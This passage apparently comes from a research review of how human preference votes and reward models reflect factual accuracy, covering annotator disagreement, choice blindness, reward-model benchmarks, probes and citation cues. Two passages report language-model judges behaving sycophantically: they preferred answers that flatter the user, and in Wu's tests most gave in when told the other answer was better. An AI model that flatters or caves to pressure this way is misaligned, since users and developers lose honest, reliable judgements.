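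Some of the disagreement came from missing information. A separate panel of physicians had labelled the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was unsettled. When the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, disagreement rose to 28.0%. This makes sense because a physician can recognise that a medical question is open and check whether the reply admits it, but can't know which other drugs the patient takes if the prompt doesn't say. Still, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the rest was chance, because no physician graded the same case twice.

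Physicians can also disagree about vague answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares two groups of physicians grading Chinese medical answers, found that many disputed answers were broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

The standards themselves can also be unclear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked people to apply yes-or-no labels to political texts, for example whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security issue. Five specialists labelled texts from two studies in their own fields, 20 texts per study. Half of the texts were easy, meaning that 13 language models largely agreed about them, and half were hard. The figures below show how often members of each group agreed with one another.

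| Annotators | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Political science PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

Random labelling would give about 50% agreement if both labels were equally common, so the specialists weren't far above chance on hard texts. With so few texts and specialists, the six-point gap between them and the crowd on those texts means little. The second row is more informative because the PhD students, who weren't specialists in these subjects, agreed with one another as often as the specialists did. The crowd's low agreement on easy texts therefore probably reflects less training or attention rather than a lack of specialist knowledge.

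Clearer rules helped more than expertise did. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for another of their tasks, adding explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the PhD students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone still has to choose the rules, though, and the students were labeling single texts rather than casting preference votes, which require weighing several qualities at once.

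Similar conflicts arise among programmers. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases where one judge favours the program that is faster on average and another considers worst-case speed. If the task doesn't specify which matters, knowing more about programming won't settle the question.

A developer's instructions can also lead experts to reward something other than the quality that matters. For the coding part of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues recruited people with work experience in software engineering. A reward model trained only on their votes picked the correct program in 54.8% of coding pairs on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained only on votes about general prompts scored 59.5%, and one trained only on votes about science prompts scored 66.7%. JudgeBench has just 42 coding pairs, so only a few answers separate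 these scores, but results on RM-Bench, a broader test, suggest that the programmers' model favored longer or more formatted answers. It chose the right answer 94.0% of the time when that answer was longer or had more formatting, but only 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer did. The model trained on general votes scored 67.5% in those harder cases. Wang and colleagues had asked the programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and they suspect that this explains the poor coding results.

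Lack of time also limits what experts can check. An expert who finds an error nine times out of ten when looking for it, but has time to check only one pair in five, has a c of 0.18, below the 0.23 needed in the earlier example. Some evidence also doesn't exist yet when people vote. A physician can judge whether advice is sound, but can't yet know whether the patient will follow it and recover.

### Help from AI models

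AI models can help identify the cases that need an expert. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' majority label was less accurate where the models disagreed more, so experts could focus on those utterances. Models from different companies gave more varied labels than models from the same company or one model told to imitate different experts. The method can't flag an error that all the models make.

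Language models can also help select and label preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model trained on preference data that people and language models curated together. The model averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, against 86.0 for a group of language models acting as judges. A version trained on less data scored 85.7, so the advantage may come as much from the amount of data as from the human guidance.

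Another idea is to show annotators an AI-written critique of each answer. In the checking model, suppose that annotators who don't check follow the critique instead of the cues, and that it favours the accurate answer on 80% of pairs. With c at 0.15, the accurate answer's share of the votes rises from 45% to 83%. But everyone sees the same critique, so on the 20% of pairs where it is wrong, the accurate answer gets votes only from the 15% of annotators who check. The fitted gap in favour of the error grows there from 0.21 to about 1.7. The critique makes votes more accurate overall, but it also makes the remaining errors much harder to notice, because 85% of annotators vote for them.

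Some evidence suggests that critiques help a model judge answers. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique before giving a score, it reached 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.7% for their best ordinary reward model. The two started from different language models, so the critique may not account for the whole gain. They didn't test critiques on people.

AI judges don't always make the same errors as people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared ordinary answers with versions altered to show a particular fault. Language-model judges preferred the version that flattered the user about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. On SciArena, the best model judge matched the researchers' votes on 65.1% of pairs, whereas two researchers with similar backgrounds agreed on 82%. Models did better in the study of empathy, where their median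 agreement with experts was 0.60, well above the crowd's, but their agreement on whether a reply was dismissive was only 0.17.

It is safer to help annotators by giving them more evidence and leaving the judgement to them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) mentions annotation tools that let people preview a cited source next to the answer, and recommends giving AI judges access to the cited documents. A preview makes checking quicker, which raises c directly, but it can still mislead annotators if the source is wrong or the tool shows the wrong passage.

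### Choices that people don't remember making

Annotators may not reliably remember even an informed vote. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched what they chose. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After half of their choices, they had to explain why they preferred the answer now on the screen. In four cases per person, that was the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection.

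Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 switches. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, but when the screen showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some people may have noticed more than they reported. Only an explicit statement that the answer was the wrong one counted as detection, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the answer that the person had chosen.

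Wu argues that preferences are partly constructed when people are asked about them. But the switch came after the vote, so the experiment doesn't show that the votes were arbitrary. It casts more doubt on the explanations people gave. Many projects, including HelpSteer3-Preference, ask annotators to justify their choices, and a developer might read those justifications to learn whether accuracy or style decided the vote. If people can fluently justify a choice they didn't make, their reasons for real choices are weak evidence of why they made them.

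Whether people would make the same choice again seems to depend on who is judging and what they are judging. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of these pairs were probably close calls. On SciArena, researchers who saw the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their vote 94% of the time.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected as long as their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In a separate test, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better. The 13 models with valid results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

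Wu separately trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed, since choice blindness doesn't itself reverse recorded votes. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy on held-back pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, because random reversals shrink majorities without overturning them. If 80% of annotators prefer an answer, reversing 10% of the votes at random leaves it with 74%, and reversing 30% leaves it with 62%, so the score gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

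Errors concentrated on close pairs did much more damage than random errors. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random, the smaller of two reward models changed its ranking on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the same number of labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the model changed its ranking on 40%. Real annotators' mistakes are likely to be concentrated too, because people who can't check an answer tend to follow the same cues.

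## How reward models are tested for a particular quality

Mistakes in the votes do harm only if they affect the reward model's scores, which developers can test directly. They mostly use three methods, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another. Ranking gold-labeled answers by score shows whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. Comparing scores on matched pairs, which differ in one quality and as little else as possible, shows whether that quality affects the score. Training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, shows whether those activations carry information about the quality.

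### Ranking answers with gold labels

The RewardBench 2 test from Malik and colleagues contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the right answer the highest score. A model that scored answers at random would succeed on 25% of these prompts.

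The gold labels come from a different procedure in each domain. The last column below shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average (84.1) in Malik and colleagues' results.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Source of the gold label | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models agree | 84.6 |
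| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program checks the constraint | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a rubric requires | A language model applies the rubric, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | The wrong answers respond to an altered question | 98.4 |
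| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | Manual check | 81.2 |

The ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every incorrect answer, and the score gaps among correct colours are smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect answers.

Accuracy on sets of four answers looks lower than accuracy on pairs would. A model that scores the right answer highest 66.3% of the time would score it above a randomly chosen wrong answer between 66% and 89% of the time, depending on how many of the three wrong answers outscore the right one when the model fails.

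The factuality score probably overstates how well reward models detect errors. Malik and colleagues collected some ordinary answers that happened to contain errors, and others from models they had instructed to make subtle mistakes. The naturally occurring errors were harder for reward models to catch, but using only those would have left too few prompts, so the final test mixes the two kinds, with slightly more of the induced ones. Some of the wrong answers are easy to spot, such as an explanation of cricket that mentions a "bat-smacking bonus", while a chatbot's real mistakes tend to be more plausible.

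Gold labels can also be wrong. For factuality, the developers kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed about 30% of the items. An error that both models missed would have stayed in, and the discarded items may well have been the hardest. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six doubtful items in the safety domain, fewer than in any other domain it reviewed. In one, a user asks for a *Game of Thrones* episode script. The answer labeled correct refuses on copyright grounds, while one of the answers labeled wrong outlines harmless fan fiction.

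Researchers still use RewardBench 2 in late 2026, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a record of results for 188 models, lists the test as not yet saturated, meaning that the top scores can still rise. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an average of 86.5 for another version of the Skywork model and an accuracy of 92.1 for a model it doesn't name. Such lists are only a rough guide, partly because papers score the test differently. *VERA* (2026), which studies language models as judges, uses a simpler rule for ties, so its averages aren't comparable with the original ones.

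A reward model that does well on a fixed test may do worse on other answers. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on answers that the models disagreed about. The researchers rewrote 1,000 prompts to make them unfamiliar and collected answers from a pool of 20 language models. For every two reward models, they kept the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' scores differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in the table above, came last, agreeing with the judge 24.9% of the time. An older model that averaged only 75.8 on RewardBench 2 came first, with 91.6%.

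This doesn't mean the leader is usually wrong, because Luo and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases. Their selection also depended on how they put the models' scores on a common scale, and the judge's opinion may itself be wrong. But the reversal is large enough that a developer should be wary of choosing a reward model by its benchmark rank alone.

### Changing one quality at a time

In a ranking test, a reward model may prefer the right answer because it is longer, clearer or more polite than the wrong ones. A matched pair removes most of these alternative explanations. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench's developers built such pairs for 129 general chat prompts by inserting factual errors into a GPT-4o answer. Most of the text stays the same, so a difference in score is more likely to reflect the errors. However, all of these errors were inserted deliberately,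 and reward models seem to be better at catching such errors than ones that occur naturally.

The size of a score gap matters as well as its direction. Suppose correcting an error raises an answer's score by 0.3, while adding bullet points raises it by 0.8. The reward model would pass every matched test of accuracy, since the corrected version always scores higher. But if the two effects add up, a bulleted answer with the error would score 0.5 above a plain answer without it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the RLHF formula would multiply the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by exp(10), or about 22,000. A useful matched test therefore also measures how much the score changes when someone edits a feature that shouldn't matter.

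Instead of editing answers, researchers can search existing ratings for pairs that differ mainly in one quality. One researcher did this in an audit of ArmoRM, a reward model that is unusually easy to examine because it produces 19 labelled scores, such as "correctness" and "verbosity", before combining them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it from a reward model that had already learned from pairwise comparisons. They froze that model and fitted each labelled score as a weighted sum of its final activations, using ratings of single answers. People supplied some of these ratings and GPT-4 supplied others. The final score is

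final score = sum over labels of [weight for this prompt × (labelled score − λ × verbosity score)]

A small additional network sets the weights, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. Most of the labelled scores rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose a λ for each label to remove that correlation.

The audit tested whether each labelled score was higher for the answer that people had preferred. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only 1 of the 19 scores met the researcher's standard, which included being right at least 65% of the time. On the original RewardBench, 17 met it. The researcher counted 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on five qualities, but must have used a looser standard there, because at least four of the 18 were right less than 65% of the time.

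The researcher then built matched pairs from the HelpSteer2 ratings. The two answers in each pair differed by at least two points in one quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, and by at most one point in each of the others. The table shows how often each labelled score favoured the preferred or higher-rated answer.

| Labelled score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all qualities varying | HelpSteer2, matched pairs |
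|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |

The verbosity score matched people's choice of answer 39% of the time, and raters' judgments of which answer was more verbose 95% of the time. Even a perfect measure of verbosity would match fewer than half of the choices in HH-RLHF if people there tended to choose the less verbose answer. The 39% is therefore no evidence that the score was measuring the wrong thing.

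Matching made almost no difference for correctness. Even when raters saw a clear gap in correctness, the correctness score agreed with them less than two-thirds of the time. For a developer who cares about accuracy, this result is more worrying than the low figure on HH-RLHF.

The audit is a single researcher's blog post, and its results need to be replicated. The complexity figure comes from only 35 matched pairs. Some of the audit's score names, such as "engagement" and "depth", don't appear in the list published by ArmoRM's developers, so it may have mislabelled some of the 19 scores. The five names in the table do appear there. ArmoRM also learned these five scores from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with the same rating categories, so good results on HelpSteer2 are less surprising.

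### Decodable is not the same as rewarded

An internal probe tests for a quality using the reward model's activations instead of its reward score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce MRMBench, which covers six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each one, they freeze the reward model, run it on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and record the activations at the end of each answer. They train a linear classifier to predict the label from those activations, then measure its accuracy on about 1,000 new answers. The easy version has two categories, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds one in between.

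Some of the high accuracies mean little. Five reward models get exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, and two get exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, as we would expect if those classifiers had learned to always give the more common label. A probe's accuracy is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of always guessing that label.

Even an excellent probe shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that someone could read it off from the activations. The reward model may make no use of it. In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum:

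score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the final activations, the w's are learned weights, and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, one that tracks accuracy and has weight 0, and one that tracks polish and has weight 1. A probe could identify accurate answers perfectly, but correcting an error would leave the score unchanged. If accurate answers tended to be more polished, this reward model would still do well on a ranking test of accuracy. A matched pair of answers that differed in accuracy but were equally polished would reveal the problem, because both would get the same score.

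Huo and colleagues also use the activations to explain individual scores. They group labelled answers into clusters and measure how close a new answer is to each cluster's centre. They take closeness to the harmlessness clusters, for instance, as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness, but the two-activation example shows why this doesn't follow. The distances can still indicate how far to trust a score, and Huo and colleagues report that using them in training improved the language model's win rate on a standard test by 5.2 percentage points.

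To find out what a score depends on, researchers have to change something and see whether the score changes. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether each component's contribution to the score predicts the effect of changing it, using ArmoRM and an earlier Skywork reward model. Each model has 64 components whose outputs add up to the final activations, so Nadaf could calculate how many points each one contributes. Nadaf then replaced each component's activations for the preferred answer with its activations for the rejected one and recalculated the score. If contributions predicted these effects well, the correlation between the components' rankings by contribution and by effect would be close to 1. It averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

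In one pair, a component in the Skywork model's last layer contributed 5.6 points, more than any other, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because other parts can compensate for a late component, whereas all later processing builds on the early ones. The comparison used just one pair for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact correlations don't mean much.

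The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes similar interventions on a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing internal features that respond to these phrases undid part of the increase. Web addresses lowered the score. A reader checked the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained "https://", compared with 199 in which only the preferred one did. The reward model may have learned from these pairs to penalise links.

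### What preference training adds

If a reward model passes both a ranking test and a matched test for accuracy, its scores reflect accuracy to some extent, but it may not have learned this from human votes.

The training labels may not come from people. Malik and colleagues note that developers also rank training answers with language models or against known solutions. The Skywork model that ranked first in Malik and colleagues' table was trained on 26 million pairs that people and language models curated together, according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Its factuality score of 84.6 therefore doesn't show how a model trained only on human votes would have scored.

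Another possible source is the language model that the developers started from. In the experiments where Malik and colleagues varied this starting model, they also varied the preference data, using two collections. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. These are the results of the best run for each combination:

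| Starting model | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Mathematics, Tulu data | Mathematics, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 |

On factuality, reward models trained on the data from GPT-4o always scored higher than those trained on the other collection, by 8 to 13 points. On mathematics, neither collection was consistently better, and with only 183 prompts, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Preference data can clearly improve how well a reward model detects factual errors. But GPT-4o also helped produce the gold labels for factuality, so part of the advantage could come from the reward models learning GPT-4o's judgments of what is accurate, including its mistakes.

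The starting model can also affect what a reward model favours. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own starting model or its relatives, even among reward models trained on the same data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) looks at two broad values that psychologists call agency (roughly, getting ahead) and communion (roughly, getting along). Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma ranked the two differently, and the rankings settled about a third of the way through training without converging. More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one family of reward models a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's abilities. The paper tested only two starting models, so it can't show how common such differences are.

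The most direct way to find out what preference training adds is to run the same test before and after it. This is hard to do with reward models, because the layer that produces the score gives meaningless numbers before training. Researchers have found several workarounds.

One way to test a reward model for a particular quality is to use a probe, which doesn't need a score. On the easy version of MRMBench, a probe identified correct answers with 69.4% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, and 72.6% in a reward model of the same size and family. Accuracy on harmlessness rose more, from 80.4% to 90.9%. So most of the information about correctness that the probe could detect was already in the chat model. Reward training doesn't always help. A probe identified harmlessness with 78.1% accuracy in a Llama 2 chat model but only 54.5% in UltraRM, a reward model of the same size.

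Another approach is to study language models that act as judges, since they can compare answers before any further training. *VERA* adapted such judges using AI judgements and votes from Chatbot Arena, without any training aimed at safety, and they lost much of their ability to judge it. On RewardBench 2's safety prompts, the smaller judge's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, and the larger judge's fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. In the other five domains, the smaller judge scored higher after the adaptation than the judges *VERA* used for comparison.

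It is also possible to compare two reward models, only one of which has learned from the dataset in question. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer in the dataset for 19 features. Two were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were features that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted a regression to each reward model's scores:

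score = constant for the prompt + sum over features of (imprint × 1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not) + error

The constant accounts for what the answers to a prompt have in common, so the estimates depend on differences between those answers. A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same. After training on HH-RLHF, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The share of pairs in which the human choice got the higher score rose from 57% to 74%. But in 8% of pairs, the earlier model gave the human choice the higher score and the later model did not.

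These figures are good evidence that the reward model learned something about harmlessness from HH-RLHF, or at least about what GPT-4 Turbo labels as harmless. But they are associations, so an unlabelled feature could account for part of an imprint. Revel and colleagues therefore also had answers rewritten, and found that a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human choice. Their earlier model had already learned from three other datasets, including comparisons of summaries, so the change in imprint measures what HH-RLHF added to those datasets, not what preference training as a whole added to pretraining.

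## Factual accuracy

When PRISM's 1,500 participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness and no other value reached 25% (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). But a reward model learns from people's choices, which may differ from what they ask for.

### How much an error lowers a rating

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much accuracy counts in people's overall judgements. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds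 of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the first group's ratings from the second group's marks. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request also lowered them, but by much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no weight, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts.

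Factual errors may have counted against answers more than the regression suggests. Annotators agreed less about them than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marks tend to shrink a regression weight. The marks also partly reflected annotators' general impression of the text. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators marked factual errors more often in these texts, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

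The second group also gave overall ratings after marking the errors, and these ratings tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the first group's did. Asking annotators to look for errors before they vote may therefore give accuracy more weight.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautious or assertive. Crowd workers again marked the errors. The three researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error, to estimate the actual number of errors. The table leaves out refusals.

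| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to the crowd | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

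The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so we can't conclude that assertive answers contain more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither problem is likely to explain why their figure for assertive answers differs elevenfold from the crowd's.

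The crowd's figures are majority votes of about four annotators per answer, so they hide errors that only one annotator noticed. If the annotators worked independently and never marked a correct answer as wrong, the figures would fit a single annotator noticing about 55% of the errors in cautious answers, 30% in ordinary ones and 18% in assertive ones. The 55% is probably too high, since hesitant wording may lead people to suspect errors that aren't there. In the earlier example, where cues favoured the error, annotators had to check more than 23% of the time for the accurate answer to win. Assertive wording alone could push them below that threshold, and these annotators were looking for errors, which ordinary voters may not do.

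Answers that a third group judged more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), as did answers in more complex language (0.53). Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raises ratings or good answers sound more assertive. Refusals may account for some of the correlation with assertiveness, because the instruction to be cautious raised their share from 3.5% to 24%. A confident tone is a reliable cue to accuracy only if the model is well calibrated.

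### Citations as a cue

A citation should help a reader check a claim, but it can also persuade a reader who never opens it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 12,652 votes, gathered over seven weeks in 2025 on a public site where visitors compared two unnamed models that could search the web. In the paper's Bradley-Terry model, answers with more citations tended to win (a weight of 0.209), as did longer ones.

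To test whether the content of citations affected preferences, the researchers downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting and irrelevant citations had the nearly equal weights mentioned earlier (0.285 and 0.273). For either type, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalised scale gives an answer a 57% chance of winning if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

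These weights measure how persuasive citations are, not how much voters value accuracy. A claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant, and a page that supports a claim can be wrong. The weights are also correlations from a fairly small sample. A language model labelled the sample, and people checked some of the labels.

In slides for a 2026 conference, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users are "not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". That goes a little too far, because voters on the site tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia, and often had a good reason. When the researchers read some of these answers, they found that the cited articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for a question about current events.

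Researchers seem less swayed by the number of citations. On SciArena, their votes favoured supporting citations over irrelevant ones, and Zhao and colleagues found a weight of only 0.039 for the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analysed 12,249 of the same votes and also controlled for the variety of sources and the amount of unique content. With these controls, more citations made an answer slightly less likely to win, while more varied sources made it slightly more likely to win.

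However, expert audiences don't always resist the cue. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes votes on AI-written literature reviews in which the number of citations was almost decisive. One losing review had only five citations and so had probably missed relevant work, which means some of these votes may have rewarded real coverage. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) shows more clearly that the cue can mislead. Over three rounds, its evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed some factual errors.

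### Errors that readers can see

How well votes can penalise an error depends on what an annotator needs to notice it. Annotators can spot some errors using only the text and common knowledge, such as the "bat-smacking bonus" in the explanation of cricket, or a contradiction within an answer.

People penalise citation errors. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* examined 169 pairs of answers to research questions, judged by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level training. In some answers the numbered citations didn't match the reference list, which can happen when a model invents a source. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. Four language models that judged the same pairs showed no comparable penalty.

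The value of c in the checking model can therefore be close to 1 for visible errors, and votes can train a reward model to prefer the accurate answer. The size of the penalty depends on what else differs between the two answers. In the same 169 pairs, an equivalent increase in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points, so a longer answer could win despite its faulty references.

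### Errors that take a lookup

Other errors are easy to confirm but hard to notice, such as a wrong date in a plausible biography. The annotator has to suspect the claim, find a source and read it. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and one is false. An annotator who checks three of them at random finds the false one 15% of the time. If cues favour the error as before, so that annotators who miss it choose the accurate answer 35% of the time (q = 0.35), the accurate answer would get about 45% of the votes. If the answer made 40 claims, checking three would find the error 7.5% of the time, and the accurate answer would get about 40%.

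Checking can also take much longer than an annotator would normally spend on a pair. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes per claim when they fact-checked PRISM conversations. They treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they had found no reputable source by then.

People are also poor at knowing when to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to look for information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer, as were people who rated their own familiarity higher. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. An annotator who trusts the system will therefore tend not to check an answer in the cases where checking would change their vote.

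There is evidence on the other side. Miroyan and colleagues put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, on an ordinary chat site where visitors didn't expect the models to search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well in 544 comparisons. The version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and 245 were ties. But on questions asking for a specific fact, voters preferred the version with search, by a margin that chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

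Voters couldn't see any citations, so something else must have made the difference. Some may have known or looked up the right answer, and others may have liked exact dates and figures. In a sample of answers to factual questions, the version with search gave such details in 54% of its answers and the other version in 41%, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. If voters did favor exact details, this led them towards the version with access to current sources. In the checking model, q may be above 1/2 for such questions.

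Length also mattered less on factual questions, where its weight was 0.156, less than half its weight across all questions. A short correct answer therefore has a better chance of being preferred on these questions than the overall weight suggests.

### Obscure and recent facts

For some claims, even an annotator who looks for evidence may find nothing, or only an out-of-date page. A few annotators will already know the answer, but they have little effect on the vote totals. One PRISM user who was an expert on comics caught a model inventing something about comics. If 1 annotator in 20 knows the fact and the rest follow cues that favour the accurate answer 35% of the time, that answer gets 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.35, or about 38% of the votes.

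Sending each question to someone who knows the subject would solve the problem of voters missing errors about obscure facts. Sites such as SciArena partly do this, since researchers there ask about topics that interest them. But even the researchers who reviewed SciArena votes didn't always know the subject well enough to judge those votes.

Votes about recent facts can also become outdated. Someone who preferred "Jacob Zuma" to another name in 2017 was right, but a reward model trained on that vote would still learn to favour the wrong president today. More careful annotators wouldn't help, because the vote was correct when the annotator cast it. Votes can encode only a general habit for handling changing facts, such as giving the date of the information or recommending a recent source, as the winning answer in the PRISM example did.

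### Comparing votes with fact-checks

The most direct test would be to fact-check both answers in many pairs and see how often people chose the more accurate one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did something like this with a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained errors. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. This shows that people sometimes prefer a less accurate answer, but the sample is far too small to show how often.

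Miroyan and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison between whole models. They tested ten of the models from their site on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The table shows two of these models.

| Model with web search | Correct on SimpleQA | Win rate on Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 29.3% |

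All ten models scored between 89% and 93% on SimpleQA, so differences in their accuracy on short questions can hardly explain the wide range of win rates. Voters may still have considered accuracy. Fewer than a fifth of the prompts on the site asked for a specific fact, and the models may have differed more in the accuracy of their longer answers.

Reward models catch many factual errors, as the RewardBench 2 scores show, but this ability doesn't necessarily come from human votes. Some of the benchmark's gold labels are also wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged 20 of the RewardBench 2 factuality questions and found that about half of those were mislabeled.

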